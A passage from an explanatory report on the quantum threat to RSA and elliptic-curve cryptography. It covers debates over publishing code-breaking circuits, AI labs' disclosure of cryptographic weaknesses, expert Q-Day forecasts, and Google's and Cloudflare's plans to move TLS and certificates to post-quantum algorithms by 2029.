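His other objection concerns the researchers' safety. A zero-knowledge proof hides the method but reveals who knows it, so a criminal or a hostile government could threaten those people until they gave it up. Gidney thinks it would be idiotic to publish such a proof once working machines existed. He concluded that the experiment had negligible benefits and many drawbacks, and that "we should just publish openly."

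The timing supports him, although one case can't prove much. Gidney had the improvement for about ten months before Google announced it, and nobody else published anything like it in that time. Schrottenloher published similar circuits two months after the announcement. But he was already an expert on this problem and might have found them soon anyway, particularly since the paper with the clue had been out for only a few months.

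Gidney's reasons apply to announcing a result while hiding the method. Complete silence would have avoided all the problems he describes, because it would have created no publicity, no target for other researchers to aim at, and no list of people to threaten. His case for openness therefore also depends on the view, which Google shares, that defenders need to know how large a machine an attack would take. A team that publishes that number has already given rivals much of the help he describes, so it gains little by hiding the method.

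### What the two months were worth

No attacker could have used the circuits between March and June, because existing quantum computers were hundreds or thousands of times too small. Two months of secrecy would matter only shortly before Q-Day. Even then, it would help only if defenders used the time, and large organisations need years to replace their cryptography.

The secrecy also made other people's work harder. Cain and colleagues had to guess what mix of operations Google's computation contained, which made their running-time estimates less certain. Companies and governments that wanted to check Google's estimate had to trust software that turned out to have serious bugs. These problems were modest, and the publicity may have helped by making the warning more widely known.

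Justin Drake, a co-author of the Google paper, drew the opposite conclusion from Gidney's. He advised people to assume that researchers would censor the best algorithms from then on, whether for moral or commercial reasons or under government pressure. *How zero-knowledge proofs make quantum circuits "private"*, which quotes him, adds that he would regard a sudden lack of academic papers as a sign of this. No such gap has appeared so far for elliptic curves, and several groups published further reductions between June and November. But these papers can't rule out that somebody has a better design and hasn't published it.

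### Aaronson and the comparison with 1940

In December 2025, Aaronson warned in *More on whether useful quantum computing is "imminent"* that he expected researchers at some point to stop publishing estimates for breaking deployed cryptography, and that this point might already have passed. He recalled that Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls estimated in March 1940 how much uranium-235 a bomb would need, and sent their result through military channels instead of to a journal. Only a year before, Frisch and Lise Meitner had explained nuclear fission openly in *Nature*.

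A few weeks later, Webster and colleagues published their estimate for breaking RSA-2048 with fewer than 100,000 qubits, and Aaronson suggested on Facebook that the field should discuss whether to publish such work. The cryptographer Nadia Heninger replied that her colleagues had been discussing this for decades and had decided firmly in favour of publication, often after a 90-day wait. In *On reducing the cost of breaking RSA-2048 to 100,000 physical qubits*, Aaronson wrote that her arguments had moved him towards openness. He still saw some danger in publishing circuits, since hackers might run them on quantum computers rented over the internet, but he thought this had to be weighed against a loud public warning that would get people to replace their cryptography sooner.

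When he learned of Google's plan in advance, he thought of Frisch and Peierls again. The cryptographers he most respected told him again that publishing was the right course, and that if this terrified people still using vulnerable systems, perhaps they needed to be terrified. By April he doubted that Google's secrecy would help for long, because other groups might soon find the circuits once they knew it was possible, and within two months this happened.

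Babbush and colleagues describe Aaronson as having wavered between total non-disclosure and full transparency. This is a little unfair to his December post, in which he predicted secrecy and used the prediction to urge people to upgrade, but did not really recommend secrecy. His opinion moved in one direction over the winter, though he kept returning to the historical comparison.

The comparison with Frisch and Peierls doesn't fit Google's decision very well. They kept their estimate secret because the estimate itself was dangerous, since it showed that a bomb was small enough to build. Google published its estimate and withheld the method. A city in 1940 could also do little with the knowledge that a bomb might need only a small amount of uranium, whereas people who learn that a quantum computer could break their keys can switch to different ones. This is the strongest reason for treating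 cryptography differently from nuclear weapons, but it is weaker for devices whose keys nobody can replace.

### Oratomic's omissions and the US government

Oratomic faced the same choice as Google but decided differently. Cain and colleagues published the full codes for their smaller machines, but they left out how AI had helped to find them and have not yet released the codes for their fastest designs. They may have left some of this out deliberately, out of caution, and some because the work is unfinished.

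Both teams talked to the US government before they published. Babbush and Neven wrote that Google had "engaged with the U.S. government" to share the research responsibly, but didn't name an agency or describe the outcome. Bluvstein told Ostrovsky that members of the Oratomic team had briefed officials, but would not name the officials' agencies. According to Aaronson, who had no part in either paper, the National Security Agency (NSA) and NIST would normally have a say in such a publication. The NSA has an interest in both defending and breaking cryptography, because it protects American government communications and spies on foreign ones.

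Neither company has said that officials asked it to remove anything. The objections Gidney described could have come from the government, from Google's own security staff or from his co-authors. Bluvstein said the Oratomic paper was the first he had written that made him think "this has implications for society", which suggests that Oratomic may have approached officials on its own initiative.

### The dispute over AI's findings in December 2026

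The question of what to publish arose again in December, this time over weaknesses that AI companies had found in the mathematics of cryptography. On 2 December the NSA and two other federal bodies announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. In a separate notice the same day, the NSA alone called the discoveries a significant threat to systems that protect sensitive information. Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two statements, according to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always Existed* (2026).

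On 5 December Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI answered with a joint statement. They said that researchers at each company, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had reported the weaknesses to the government, restricted access to the findings, and consulted officials closely about what to disclose and when. They will not publish their methods or say exactly when they made the discoveries. They defended testing their models' cryptographic abilities before release, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act.

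The companies did not name any algorithm. They said the weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards, which rely on different mathematics, and recommended moving to those standards quickly. The standards replace RSA and elliptic curves, so the advice suggests that the weaknesses affect one or both of these, but their statement does not confirm it. The Rupture Brief notes that the companies left open whether the mathematics behind Bitcoin's signatures is affected.

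These weaknesses are separate from the attacks in the March papers, which use Shor's algorithm, a well-known method that needs a quantum computer. The companies described a previously unknown flaw in the underlying mathematics and did not say that exploiting it would take a quantum computer. If an ordinary computer is enough, defenders can't rely on the years that engineers still need to build a quantum one. But the companies said there was no immediate threat to the public, so an attack may be impractical for some other reason. Their findings don't change Google's or Oratomic's qubit estimates.

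Anthropic's published work on lattices is another separate matter. In *Will AI really defeat cryptography?*, the cryptographer Eli Ben-Sasson (2026) explains that Anthropic had announced an algorithm that could in theory solve some of the problems behind the new generation of cryptography, not the current one. The NSA issued its warning soon afterwards, which made the two easy to confuse. The companies say in their joint statement that the undisclosed weaknesses have no connection with the lattice papers. Their assurance about NIST's standards therefore applies to those weaknesses and doesn't settle what the lattice papers mean for the standards, two of which are based on lattice problems.

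Anthropic had also been open about its earlier findings. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described in detail how Claude had found better attacks on HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the common cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. The company has published attacks on cryptography that nobody depends on yet, while withholding attacks on cryptography in everyday use. This way of deciding what to withhold is more familiar than Google's, and closer to how software researchers treat a flaw before a fix is available.

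Shafi Goldwasser, an MIT professor and co-inventor of the zero-knowledge proof, argued against slowing such research. In *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026), she favours careful disclosure but thinks nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. She also thinks cryptography becomes stronger when people test it hard. According to EconoTimes' *Goldwasser Urges Faster Post-Quantum Preparation as AI Advances* (2026), she says the recent findings don't show that current encryption is failing, but do make it more urgent to build systems whose cryptography can be changed easily. Anthropic and OpenAI cited her essay in their defence.

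The companies' own account supports her. Two competing laboratories separately found weaknesses within a few months, so a third with similar models could probably do so too, even if the two did not find the same ones. Slowing research at two American companies would not stop others from finding them. But her argument is about whether to do the research, and it allows for keeping a dangerous result secret for a while. Anthropic and OpenAI have done that, and have revealed much less than Google did. They have not named an algorithm, so rivals have a less precise target than Google's gate counts gave them. This avoids part of the problem Gidney described, but it also means outsiders cannot check how serious the weaknesses are.

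The practical advice is the same whichever algorithm turns out to be weak. Anthropic and OpenAI say they will finish moving their systems to post-quantum cryptography in the first half of 2027, several years earlier than they had planned. They say they will finish moving their most critical systems before that.

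## How security researchers and physicists judged the threat

Most of the researchers who commented on the two March papers advised starting to replace RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography now. They disagreed far more about when Q-Day would come, with expectations ranging from 2029 to never. Several who urged haste said they did not expect a code-breaking quantum computer soon.

### Expecting a machine around 2030

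Bas Westerbaan, a researcher at Cloudflare, told Ostrovsky that the results were "a real shock" and that his company would have to speed up considerably. He explained in a post for Cloudflare (2026) that breaking a key takes progress in hardware, error correction and algorithms. Different people work on each, and an advance in one makes advances in the others more valuable.

Oratomic's main memory holds 1,224 logical qubits, just enough for the 1,200 in Google's computation. Litinski's earlier computation needs more than 2,200 and would not have fitted. Google's computation is also shorter, with 90 million gates instead of Litinski's 200 million. Oratomic's machine would take 264 days to break a key with Google's computation, but nearly 590 with Litinski's, even if it had enough memory.

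But the two papers' gains multiply only if the same machine can use both. Google's chips lack the long-range connections between qubits that Oratomic's codes require, and Oratomic's atoms are too slow to break a key in minutes. Westerbaan also called 10,000 qubits "shockingly low" without mentioning that a machine of that size would take almost three years to break each key.

He also argued from the number of competing approaches. Several laboratories are working on each of the main types of hardware, and most types have made good progress on problems that looked open-ended a few years ago. Anyone who dismisses the threat has to believe that every type will stall. This is a good reply to people who think the machine will never exist, but it is weaker evidence about when it will arrive, since all the approaches could keep improving and still need until 2040.

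Westerbaan concluded that Q-Day had moved well forward from the usual forecasts of 2035 or later. He also thought Google was worried about 2030, though Google has not published such a forecast. He inferred this from Google's decision to put signatures ahead of encryption. A company that thought Q-Day was distant would put encryption first, since the only risk for now would be that someone records traffic to decrypt later. According to Cloudflare, the chief technology officer of IBM Quantum Safe, IBM's business in quantum-resistant security, could not rule out "moonshot attacks" on high-value targets as early as 2029. That is much weaker than expecting such attacks, and IBM sells both quantum computers and protection against them. Cloudflare also sells security, but it includes post-quantum cryptography in every plan at no extra charge.

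Scott Aaronson's warnings became stronger during April. On April 1, he guessed that the two papers had brought a code-breaking machine "maybe a year" closer, though no one knows how many years remain. Aaronson (2026) reported in *Will you heed my warnings NOW?* that by April 29 some of the most reputable people in hardware and error correction were telling him such a machine should be possible by around 2029. He trusts their judgement above his own, but he didn't name them, and he added that they might be overoptimistic and that he was "not a timing guy". Before the papers appeared, he had already told Semafor, in *Cryptography must prepare for quantum computing, Google warns*, that moving to quantum-resistant cryptography by 2029 "would be wise".

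PostQuantum's *Scott Aaronson Sounds the Alarm* (2026) treats Aaronson's post as evidence that the uncertainty about Q-Day has narrowed. One date from unnamed experts can't show that, and the people who know the hardware best often work for companies that raise money by promising early success. Marin Ivezic, who wrote the article, runs a consultancy that sells migration advice.

Aaronson also said that the leading companies have no plans to wait for defenders. They argue that American companies working in the open should build a code-breaking quantum computer before Chinese or Russian intelligence does so in secret. Aaronson asked whether this argument was suspiciously convenient and compared it to the ones AI companies make for racing towards superintelligence.

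### Early migration without an early machine

Craig Gidney, who designed Google's circuits, put the chance of a code-breaking machine "within years" at 10 to 50 per cent, but didn't say how many years he meant. He still called the risk "dispositive" for people whose job is security, meaning that it settles the question.

Filippo Valsorda, who maintains cryptographic software for the programming language Go, framed the same argument as a bet. In *A Cryptography Engineer's Perspective on Quantum Computing Timelines*, Valsorda (2026) asks his colleagues whether they are sure that no code-breaking quantum computer will exist in 2030. He doesn't claim to understand the physics, but he doesn't see how a non-expert who has heard the experts could put the chance below 1 per cent. Cryptographers normally accept only far smaller risks. Valsorda thinks a reviewer was right to object to a design that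 an attacker had a one in 537 million chance of breaking after an enormous computation.

That comparison makes the decision look easier than it is, because a designer can often reduce such a probability by making a number slightly longer, whereas replacing the world's signatures takes years. Valsorda had spent months on an article advising engineers to take their time adapting systems to the larger post-quantum signatures, but he abandoned it because he no longer thought there was time. One of the companies that fund his work is Ava Labs, a blockchain developer that has its own signatures to replace.

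Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, was more sceptical about the date. He expected no useful quantum computer anywhere near 2029, but he called Google's deadline of that year a good move because "crypto-agility is always a good thing" (Schneier, 2026). Crypto-agility is the ability to change a system's algorithms without rebuilding it. Two years earlier, in *Quantum Computing Skeptics*, he had written that nobody knew whether building a quantum computer was as hard as landing a person on the Moon or as hard as landing one on the Sun (Schneier, 2024).

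A reader of Schneier's blog objected that swapping one set of algorithms for another isn't agility, especially when some of the proposed replacements have already failed. This is a fair warning to companies that build in the new algorithms as rigidly as the old ones, but Schneier's reason still holds, and would even if nobody ever built a quantum computer. The weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI announced in December, which may be exploitable without a quantum computer, are the kind of surprise he had in mind.

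EFF's *Yikes, Encryption's Y2K Moment is Coming Years Early* (2026) compares the migration to the work done before the year 2000, when programmers corrected software that stored years as two digits. In both cases, a huge number of systems need updates before a deadline. If systems aren't updated in time for this one, an attacker with a quantum computer could plant malware in them or impersonate their users. EFF's Erica Portnoy points out that, unlike programmers in 1999, today's owners also have to worry about encrypted data that somebody has already copied, because updating later won't stop an attacker from decrypting it.

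Unlike the Y2K bug, Q-Day also has no known date, and it could pass unnoticed because the owner of the first machine might hide it and quietly read recorded traffic. According to Cloudflare, Sophie Schmieg of Google has compared that possibility to the breaking of the Enigma cipher in the Second World War.

### Doubts about the engineering

Physicists who doubted the timetable were mostly concerned about the engineering. In *Expert commentary*, Andersen and Greplova (2026), two physicists at the Delft institute QuTech, see "enormous engineering challenges" for both chip-based and atomic machines. Chip-based machines must grow from a few hundred qubits to hundreds of thousands. Atomic machines are closer to the number they need but must still reach the required speed, stability and control.

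Maria Violaris of Oxford Quantum Circuits, which builds superconducting quantum computers, told Physics World that the smallest design in the Oratomic paper relies mostly on abilities that laboratories have demonstrated separately. She said the faster designs need future innovations.

Mark Saffman, a physicist at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, told Quanta Magazine he would like to see 100 or 1,000 qubits go through "a million rounds or something" of error correction. A million rounds would take about 17 minutes at the speed Oratomic assumes, while its 264-day computation needs about 23 billion rounds. Saffman's test is modest, and a company that expects a full machine by 2030 should be able to pass it soon.

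Mikhail Lukin of Harvard was less surprised by Oratomic's projections, which he found broadly in line with estimates by his own group and others. John Preskill, who co-wrote the Oratomic paper, saw no insurmountable obstacle but said "we just have to build these machines and see if they work".

Saffman has ties to Infleqtion, Lukin to QuEra and Preskill to Oratomic, all competing neutral-atom companies. All three have an interest in making the technology look promising, and each has some reason to play down a rival's lead. Jeff Thompson, who runs a fourth such company, called many of Oratomic's assumptions untested but still said of the move to new cryptography, "This is the time to do it," advice that offers his company no obvious benefit.

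Projections based on past growth in qubit numbers put a code-breaking machine decades away. A speaker at PQCrypto (2025), a conference on post-quantum cryptography, noted that Google had gone from 72 qubits in 2022 to 105 in 2024, a rise of about 45 per cent. At that rate, Google would reach the 20 million qubits that the speaker assumed were needed to break RSA-2048 in about 2088. It would reach the half million qubits in its own March estimate in about 2069.

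The smaller target alone brings the date forward by nearly 20 years but still leaves it more than 40 years away. The speaker listed other obstacles, including cosmic rays and more than 100 gigabytes of error data to process per second. But a projection based on two chips could easily be wrong. Google's researchers expect progress to come in jumps, and the chip IBM announced in November 2026 has 520 qubits, more than four times as many as its predecessor.

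### Why nobody has factored a large number

Peter Gutmann, a security researcher at the University of Auckland, thinks the subject is a distraction. In the summary of a conference talk, he calls code-breaking by quantum computer a problem that "all the empirical evidence shows doesn't exist". His main evidence is that quantum computers have made no progress at factoring, and sceptics joke that a home computer, an abacus and a dog can match the record.

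In *If quantum computers were such an imminent threat*, Westerbaan (2026) replied that factoring records are the wrong thing to watch because error correction has a large fixed overhead. A machine needs reliable logical qubits before it can run Shor's algorithm properly on even a small number, but larger numbers then require only moderately more resources. He thinks Q-Day will be uncomfortably close by the time somebody factors a 32-bit number this way.

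Others have answered with historical comparisons. The cryptographer Daniel J. Bernstein (2025) wrote that the same logic would once have shown that nobody would ever land on the Moon. Aaronson compared it to calling the Manhattan Project stalled in 1944 because it hadn't yet produced a tiny nuclear explosion. Both chose projects that succeeded, so their examples show why an early test can mislead, but not that a quantum computer will work. Experiments with error correction are better evidence, so Saffman's test would be more informative than a new factoring record.

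Gutmann's other argument, about priorities, is harder to answer. Long-running statistics show which weaknesses attackers exploit, and vulnerability to quantum computers isn't among them. In May, *Two physics experiment questions* (Gutmann, 2026) added that AI systems were already searching people's code for unknown flaws, which attackers can exploit equally well whatever cryptography the victim has chosen.

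The quantum researcher Rod Van Meter strongly agrees with Gutmann on this point but rejects his view of the hardware. He wrote in RDV Live from Tokyo's *Bollocks* (2025) that the weakness of RSA is not very high on corporate security chiefs' list of concerns. Gutmann is probably right that a company that can't keep its software patched should work on that first. But software flaws can often be fixed in days, while changing cryptography takes years, so a company that waits until quantum attacks are the most common kind will start too late.

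### Two theories that the machine will never work

Gil Kalai, a mathematician at Reichman University in Israel, has argued for two decades that large quantum computers are impossible. Yuval Boger, the chief commercial officer of QuEra, interviewed him in April.

One of Kalai's conjectures is that when two qubits are entangled, meaning they share a single quantum state, their errors must be correlated. In a large machine, this would produce bursts in which many qubits fail at once. An error-correcting code can repair only a limited number of simultaneous errors (12 for a surface code of distance 25), so a large enough burst would defeat it.

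Kalai's other theory, developed with Guy Kindler, assumes only ordinary noise. They argue that a noisy machine without error correction can do only a very limited class of calculations, which ordinary computers handle easily. Kalai believes that good error correction requires even lower error rates than outperforming an ordinary computer does. He therefore predicts that error rates will stop falling before experimenters achieve either.

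Kalai acknowledged that if Google's 2019 claim to have outperformed supercomputers stands, it directly refutes the theory he developed with Kindler. He and his colleagues examined the experiment in several papers and judged it inconclusive.

Newer experiments have made Kalai's position harder to defend. Aaronson's *NISQ and quantum supremacy did not fail*, a reply to another sceptic, lists strong candidates for a quantum advantage that others can verify, including simulations of interacting electrons on machines from Google and Quantinuum. If one of them holds up, Kalai's theory fails by his own standard.

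Kalai's theory about correlated errors would still stand, because it concerns error correction. In error correction, Google's Willow chip preserved a logical qubit more than twice as long as its best physical qubit. Kalai told Boger that such results deserve careful study but aren't yet strong enough to refute his theory. His position is reasonable, since a code-breaking machine would have to do billions of times better than an unprotected qubit, and bursts of correlated errors might appear only in larger machines.

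Kalai called his theories "not an ironclad argument" and said that policymakers should instead follow the scientific consensus that quantum computers are possible. This concession carries some weight because the opposite advice would help his professional reputation.

Tim Palmer, a physicist at Oxford, also predicts failure, but his argument relies on a modified version of quantum mechanics. In *Rational Quantum Mechanics* (2025), accepted by the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, he predicts that no quantum computer will ever factor a 2,048-bit RSA number. He says experimenters could test the underlying breakdown of standard quantum mechanics in less than five years. Some companies cited the paper as a reason to pause their migration.

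According to a summary on quantum.security, Ivezic replied that Palmer's framework is unverified and that experiments have ruled out the simplest version of a gravitational model it relies on. He added that Palmer's limit of about 1,000 useful qubits would not make everything safe. If Palmer means logical qubits, the smallest published design for breaking ECC-256 is just over the limit, at about 1,100, and another modest improvement in the algorithm could bring it under.

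### The survey behind TIME's 39 per cent

Ostrovsky cited a 2025 survey that found a 39 per cent chance of a dangerous quantum computer within a decade, but didn't name the survey. It was almost certainly the annual survey by Michele Mosca and Marco Piani for the Global Risk Institute, a Canadian organisation. Their *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* gives a range of 28 to 49 per cent, and the midpoint, 38.5, rounds to 39.

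In a survey, 26 experts, including Peter Shor, estimated how likely it was that someone would build a quantum computer able to factor an RSA-2048 number within 24 hours, giving estimates for several periods of years. According to PostQuantum's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* (2026), 12 of the experts were from Europe, nine from North America, three from Asia and two from Oceania, but none were based in China.

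The experts chose from a set of probability ranges, the middle one running from 30 to 70 per cent, instead of giving exact figures. Mosca and Piani averaged the bottoms of the chosen ranges to get 28 per cent and the tops to get 49 per cent. They call the lower figure pessimistic and the higher one optimistic, from the point of view of someone who wants a quantum computer. The gap between the two comes from the width of the ranges and is not a margin of error.

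The average also doesn't show how deeply the experts disagreed. Seven of the 26 put the ten-year chance at 5 per cent or less, while six put it above 70 per cent. Another seven chose the middle range, so the half reported as saying "approximately 50% or higher" could include experts whose own estimate was as low as 31 per cent.

A year earlier, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024) had reported 19 to 34 per cent from 32 experts. PostQuantum gives the lower figure as 14 per cent, but that was the optimistic estimate for five years. Ivezic warns that with so few respondents, two or three changing their answers could produce a headline. That is true of small changes, but an expert who moves up into the middle range raises the optimistic average by only about 1.5 points, so it would take about ten such moves to explain the whole 15-point rise. Some of the rise may still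 come from the change in who answered.

Two features of the survey may make the danger look more distant than it is. The experts answered before the March papers appeared, though they knew of Gidney's 2025 estimate for RSA. They were also judging the threat to RSA-2048, which is harder to break than ECC-256. The analyst David Shaw, in *Q-Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, argues that ECC-256 has become vulnerable much earlier than RSA-2048 and that the old benchmark is now misleading. An Oratomic machine that broke an elliptic-curve key every ten days wouldn't meet the survey's definition, because it couldn't factor an RSA-2048 number in a day.

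Mosca and Piani disclose in the Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* that they work for evolutionQ, which sells quantum-safe security products. The report's probabilities came from the people they surveyed, but Mosca and Piani chose whom to ask and how to present the answers.

### Forecasts since the papers

No later edition of the survey seems to have appeared by early December 2026, so nobody has measured how much the same experts changed their minds. Other forecasts give only a rough idea because they come from different people using different definitions.

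The most cautious official estimate came from the BSI, Germany's cybersecurity agency, which said in a study that a code-breaking machine was likely within 16 years. The BSI called this estimate conservative, and an online discussion considered what that meant (Waters and Mattsson, 2025, *BSI study "The status of quantum computer development"*). John Mattsson answered that people who are careful about security should be ready by 2040, while people who are careful with their investments shouldn't count on a machine by then. According to PostQuantum, the agency has since mentioned 15 years, or possibly ten with high-rate codes.

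Two companies published earlier dates in 2026. Project Eleven (2026) gave 2033 as its baseline, with a range from 2030 to 2042, and Forrester, in *Practical Quantum Computing By 2030 Is Likely*, judged that Q-Day is also likely by 2030. But in June, *Quantum Horizon* still treated 2035 as optimistic, even though it took account of Google's result.

| Forecast | When made | Expected Q-Day | Interest |
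|---|---|---|---|
| BSI | January 2025 | Likely by about 2040 | Government agency |
| Mosca and Piani | 2025 | 28 to 49% by about 2035 | Their firm sells quantum-safe products |
| Experts cited by Aaronson | April 2026 | Possible by around 2029 | Unknown |
| Project Eleven | May 2026 | 2033 (range 2030 to 2042) | Sells quantum security |
| Forrester | 2026 | By 2030 | Sells research and advice |

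Among forecasters with a known interest, the earliest dates for Q-Day come from firms that profit from concern about it. They may be right, but their interest is a reason to give more weight to people like Gidney, who published a method that makes the threat larger and still thinks an early machine is less likely than not.

### Secrecy time and migration time

Mosca is best known for an inequality that shows when a modest chance of an early machine is reason enough to act. An organisation adds the time its data must stay secret to the time it needs to replace its cryptography. If the total is longer than the time until Q-Day, some of its data will be exposed.

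An insurer that must keep medical claims private for ten years might start migrating at the end of 2026 and take four years, the middle of the range PostQuantum considers typical for a large company (three to five years). If Q-Day comes at the end of 2035, the insurer will have started nine years before it, five fewer than the 14 years of migration and privacy combined. A claim sent just before the migration ends, in late 2030, must stay private until late 2040, but an attacker who recorded it could read it five years earlier. Every claim sent from the end of 2025 until the migration ends could also be read before its ten years are up.

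The insurer can't protect what an attacker has already recorded, which is what the physicist Shohini Ghose meant when she said that Q-Day is "in a sense, in the past" (quoted in Caballar's 2026 article for IBM, *Q-Day has already begun. Are you ready?*). But it can still reduce the damage by replacing the encryption of its traffic first. If it finishes that part in one year, only two years of claims are exposed instead of five. If it waits three years before starting the four-year migration, eight years of claims are exposed.

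The insurer's four-year plan would expose no claims only if Q-Day came at the end of 2040 or later. Experts in the 2025 survey put the chance of a code-breaking quantum computer within 15 years at 51 to 70 per cent, so by their estimates the insurer is more likely than not to be late even if it starts immediately.

Much lower probabilities can also justify starting. The insurer will probably have to replace its cryptography eventually, so the cost of acting now is mostly that of doing the work sooner. If there is a 10 per cent chance that waiting would expose its data, starting early is worthwhile whenever the exposure would cost more than ten times as much as doing the work sooner.

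The inequality identifies data that could be exposed, but an attacker may never read it. Someone would need to have recorded the insurer's traffic and to think it worth the machine's time. Oratomic's fastest design would break about 36 elliptic-curve keys a year, and its owner would presumably start with governments and banks. An insurer therefore faces less risk than a foreign ministry, at least until machines become faster.

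For signatures the secrecy time is zero, so the insurer only has to compare its four-year migration with the time until Q-Day. It would finish five years early if Q-Day came at the end of 2035, but a year late if the experts who spoke to Aaronson are right about 2029.

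## Google and Cloudflare: moving the web to new cryptography by 2029

Google set its 2029 deadline on 25 March 2026, before either paper was public. Heather Adkins and Sophie Schmieg, who wrote the announcement according to SiliconANGLE, attributed the date to progress in quantum hardware, error correction and estimates for factoring. Cloudflare adopted the same deadline on 7 April and cited both papers. It also said the papers had prompted Google's deadline, but Google had set it before they were public. EFF's account has the same dating problem.

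Cloudflare's target covers both encryption and authentication in every product it sells. Authentication means proving, usually with a signature, that a server, user or program is genuine. Google's announcement was shorter and didn't list products, but its cloud division published a schedule in August. Neither company can complete the move alone, because visitors' browsers and customers' servers also need new software.

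### Why signatures became urgent

In 2023 Google's first priority in moving to post-quantum cryptography was encryption. Schmieg (2023), in *Post-Quantum Cryptography at Google*, ranked signatures second, and only those whose public keys are hard to change. In March 2026 Google gave authentication a higher priority and advised other engineering teams to do the same.

Upgrading encryption before signatures made sense while Q-Day seemed far away, because an eavesdropper can record traffic today and decrypt it later, while nobody can use a quantum computer to forge signatures until a capable one exists. Until then, new signatures cost money and slow down connections without making anyone safer.

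Once a code-breaking quantum computer exists, forgery is a worse problem than leaked data. Cloudflare calls data leaks "severe" and broken authentication "catastrophic". Someone who forges a login can get into a company's servers, and someone who forges the signature on a software update can run any program on every device that installs it. Defenders have to replace every vulnerable key, because an attacker can exploit a single one they missed.

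Signatures also take longer to replace. Cloudflare describes the change to post-quantum encryption as one big push, but expects authentication to take years because so many systems depend on one another. A company that needs four years could wait until 2036 to start if Q-Day comes in 2040, but would have to start in 2026 if it comes in 2030, even though the new signatures would bring no benefit for most of those four years.

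Let's Encrypt, a non-profit that issues free certificates to websites, still calls encryption the more urgent problem, and so does AWS, Amazon's cloud business, in *Migrating to quantum-resistant cryptography*. They are mostly advising people who run their own servers, many of whom haven't yet made the change that Cloudflare made in 2022. For them, the change is quick and helps immediately, so the advice doesn't really conflict with Google's.

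### Which keys an attacker would break first

Cloudflare expects early code-breaking quantum computers to be scarce and expensive, so their owners would target long-lived keys that give broad access. These include the root keys behind website certificates, the keys that sign software, and the keys that programs use to log in to one another.

Oratomic's balanced design would take 264 days to break one elliptic-curve key. A website that changed its key every three months would have discarded it long before the attack finished. But a root key can stay in use for many years, and an attacker who broke one could impersonate any of the thousands or millions of sites that are its owner's customers. Long-lived keys therefore come first in Cloudflare's plan.

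A fast machine could change the order again if its owner preferred reading recorded traffic unnoticed to attacking logins. The owner would still have to choose which connections to attack. Browsers generate a new key for each connection, so each recorded one needs its own attack, and by Google's figures one machine could break at most about 80 keys a day.

### Agreeing on a key

A browser and a website set up a secure connection with a protocol called TLS. In the current version, TLS 1.3, the browser's first message contains a public value used to agree on a secret key. With X25519, the usual elliptic-curve method, this value is 32 bytes. The post-quantum version sends an X25519 value and an ML-KEM public key together, 1,216 bytes in all. The browser and server combine the results of both methods into one key, so an attacker has to break both. If someone finds a weakness in ML-KEM, the connection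 is still as safe as with X25519 alone.

This step helps immediately, even while the website still signs with an old algorithm. An eavesdropper who only records traffic can't influence which method the two sides choose. The server signs their opening messages, including that choice, so an attacker who wanted to force them back to X25519 would need a working quantum computer to forge the signature during the connection.

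Both ends of a connection need new software, and browsers largely have it already. Chrome has used ML-KEM by default since October 2024, according to Google Chrome's *Chrome PQC* (2025). Apple's iPhones and Macs have offered it automatically since iOS 26 and macOS 26, according to Apple's *Prepare your network for quantum-secure encryption in TLS*. About half of the traffic to Cloudflare used post-quantum encryption in October 2025, and over 65 per cent did in early April 2026. By 30 April the share was more than two-thirds, according to Cloudflare (2026). The two 2026 figures exclude traffic from automated programs.

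They also cover only the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare. When Cloudflare doesn't have a copy of a page, it opens a second connection to the customer's own server, and many of those servers run older software. Ahmad, Jamal and Krivit report in *Automatic Key Exchange* that 12.8 per cent of them supported post-quantum key agreement by September 2026, up from 0.5 per cent in 2023. A visitor's bank details could therefore cross the first connection safely but cross the second in a form that a later quantum computer could read.

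Some of the delay comes from the longer message, which no longer fits into a single network packet. Some old servers and network equipment can't handle a first message that arrives in pieces. In an earlier Cloudflare test, about 0.34 per cent of servers failed to connect when they received the post-quantum value first. Cloudflare serves millions of sites, so even that small share would have meant cutting some of them off.

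As a precaution, Cloudflare opened connections with X25519 for three years while signalling that it also supported the post-quantum method. To use that method, a server had to request a second attempt. Cloudflare's engineers now test each server in advance and open with the strongest method that works. They try the change on a small part of the traffic first and undo it if problems increase. Among the servers tested so far, post-quantum connections rose from about 25 billion a day to 45 billion, and 99.2 per cent of them now succeed at the first attempt.

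### Certificates, and why the new ones are too big

Encryption is of little use if the browser has agreed on a key with an impostor. To prove its identity, the website sends a certificate, which is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular domain name. A certification authority signs the certificate after checking that the applicant controls the site. Browsers come with the public keys of a few hundred authorities, which is far easier than storing keys for about a billion servers.

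Cloudflare's *Keeping the Internet fast and secure* (2025) counts five signatures and two public keys in a typical connection. The server signs the conversation with its own key, and an authority signs the certificate that contains this key. The authority usually signs with an intermediate key, so the server must also send that key, with a signature from the root key. The last two signatures come from public logs where authorities record their certificates, so that site owners can discover any that somebody else obtained in their name.

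Nobody worried much about adding another signature while signatures were small. With ML-DSA-44, one of the smaller versions of the new signature standard, the total comes to more than 14 kilobytes:

| Size in bytes | Elliptic curve | RSA-2048 | Post-quantum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Browser's value for key agreement | 32 | Not used in TLS 1.3 | 1,216 |
| Public key in a certificate | 64 | 256 | 1,312 |
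| Signature | 64 | 256 | 2,420 |
| Five signatures and two public keys | 448 | 1,792 | 14,724 |

Let's Encrypt, citing Cloudflare's research, writes that a meaningful share of connections fail when this data grows past 10 kilobytes, and that the rest become slower. Every visitor would face slower or failed connections from the day of the change but gain no protection before Q-Day, so few companies would turn on such certificates by default.

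### Merkle Tree Certificates

Google and Cloudflare want to remove most of the signatures from the connection. In their design, an authority arranges a large batch of certificates as the leaves of a tree. It computes a hash (a short digital fingerprint) of each certificate, then a hash of each pair of hashes, and so on up to a single hash, called the tree head, which it signs. Changing one letter in any certificate would change the head, so one signature authenticates the whole batch.

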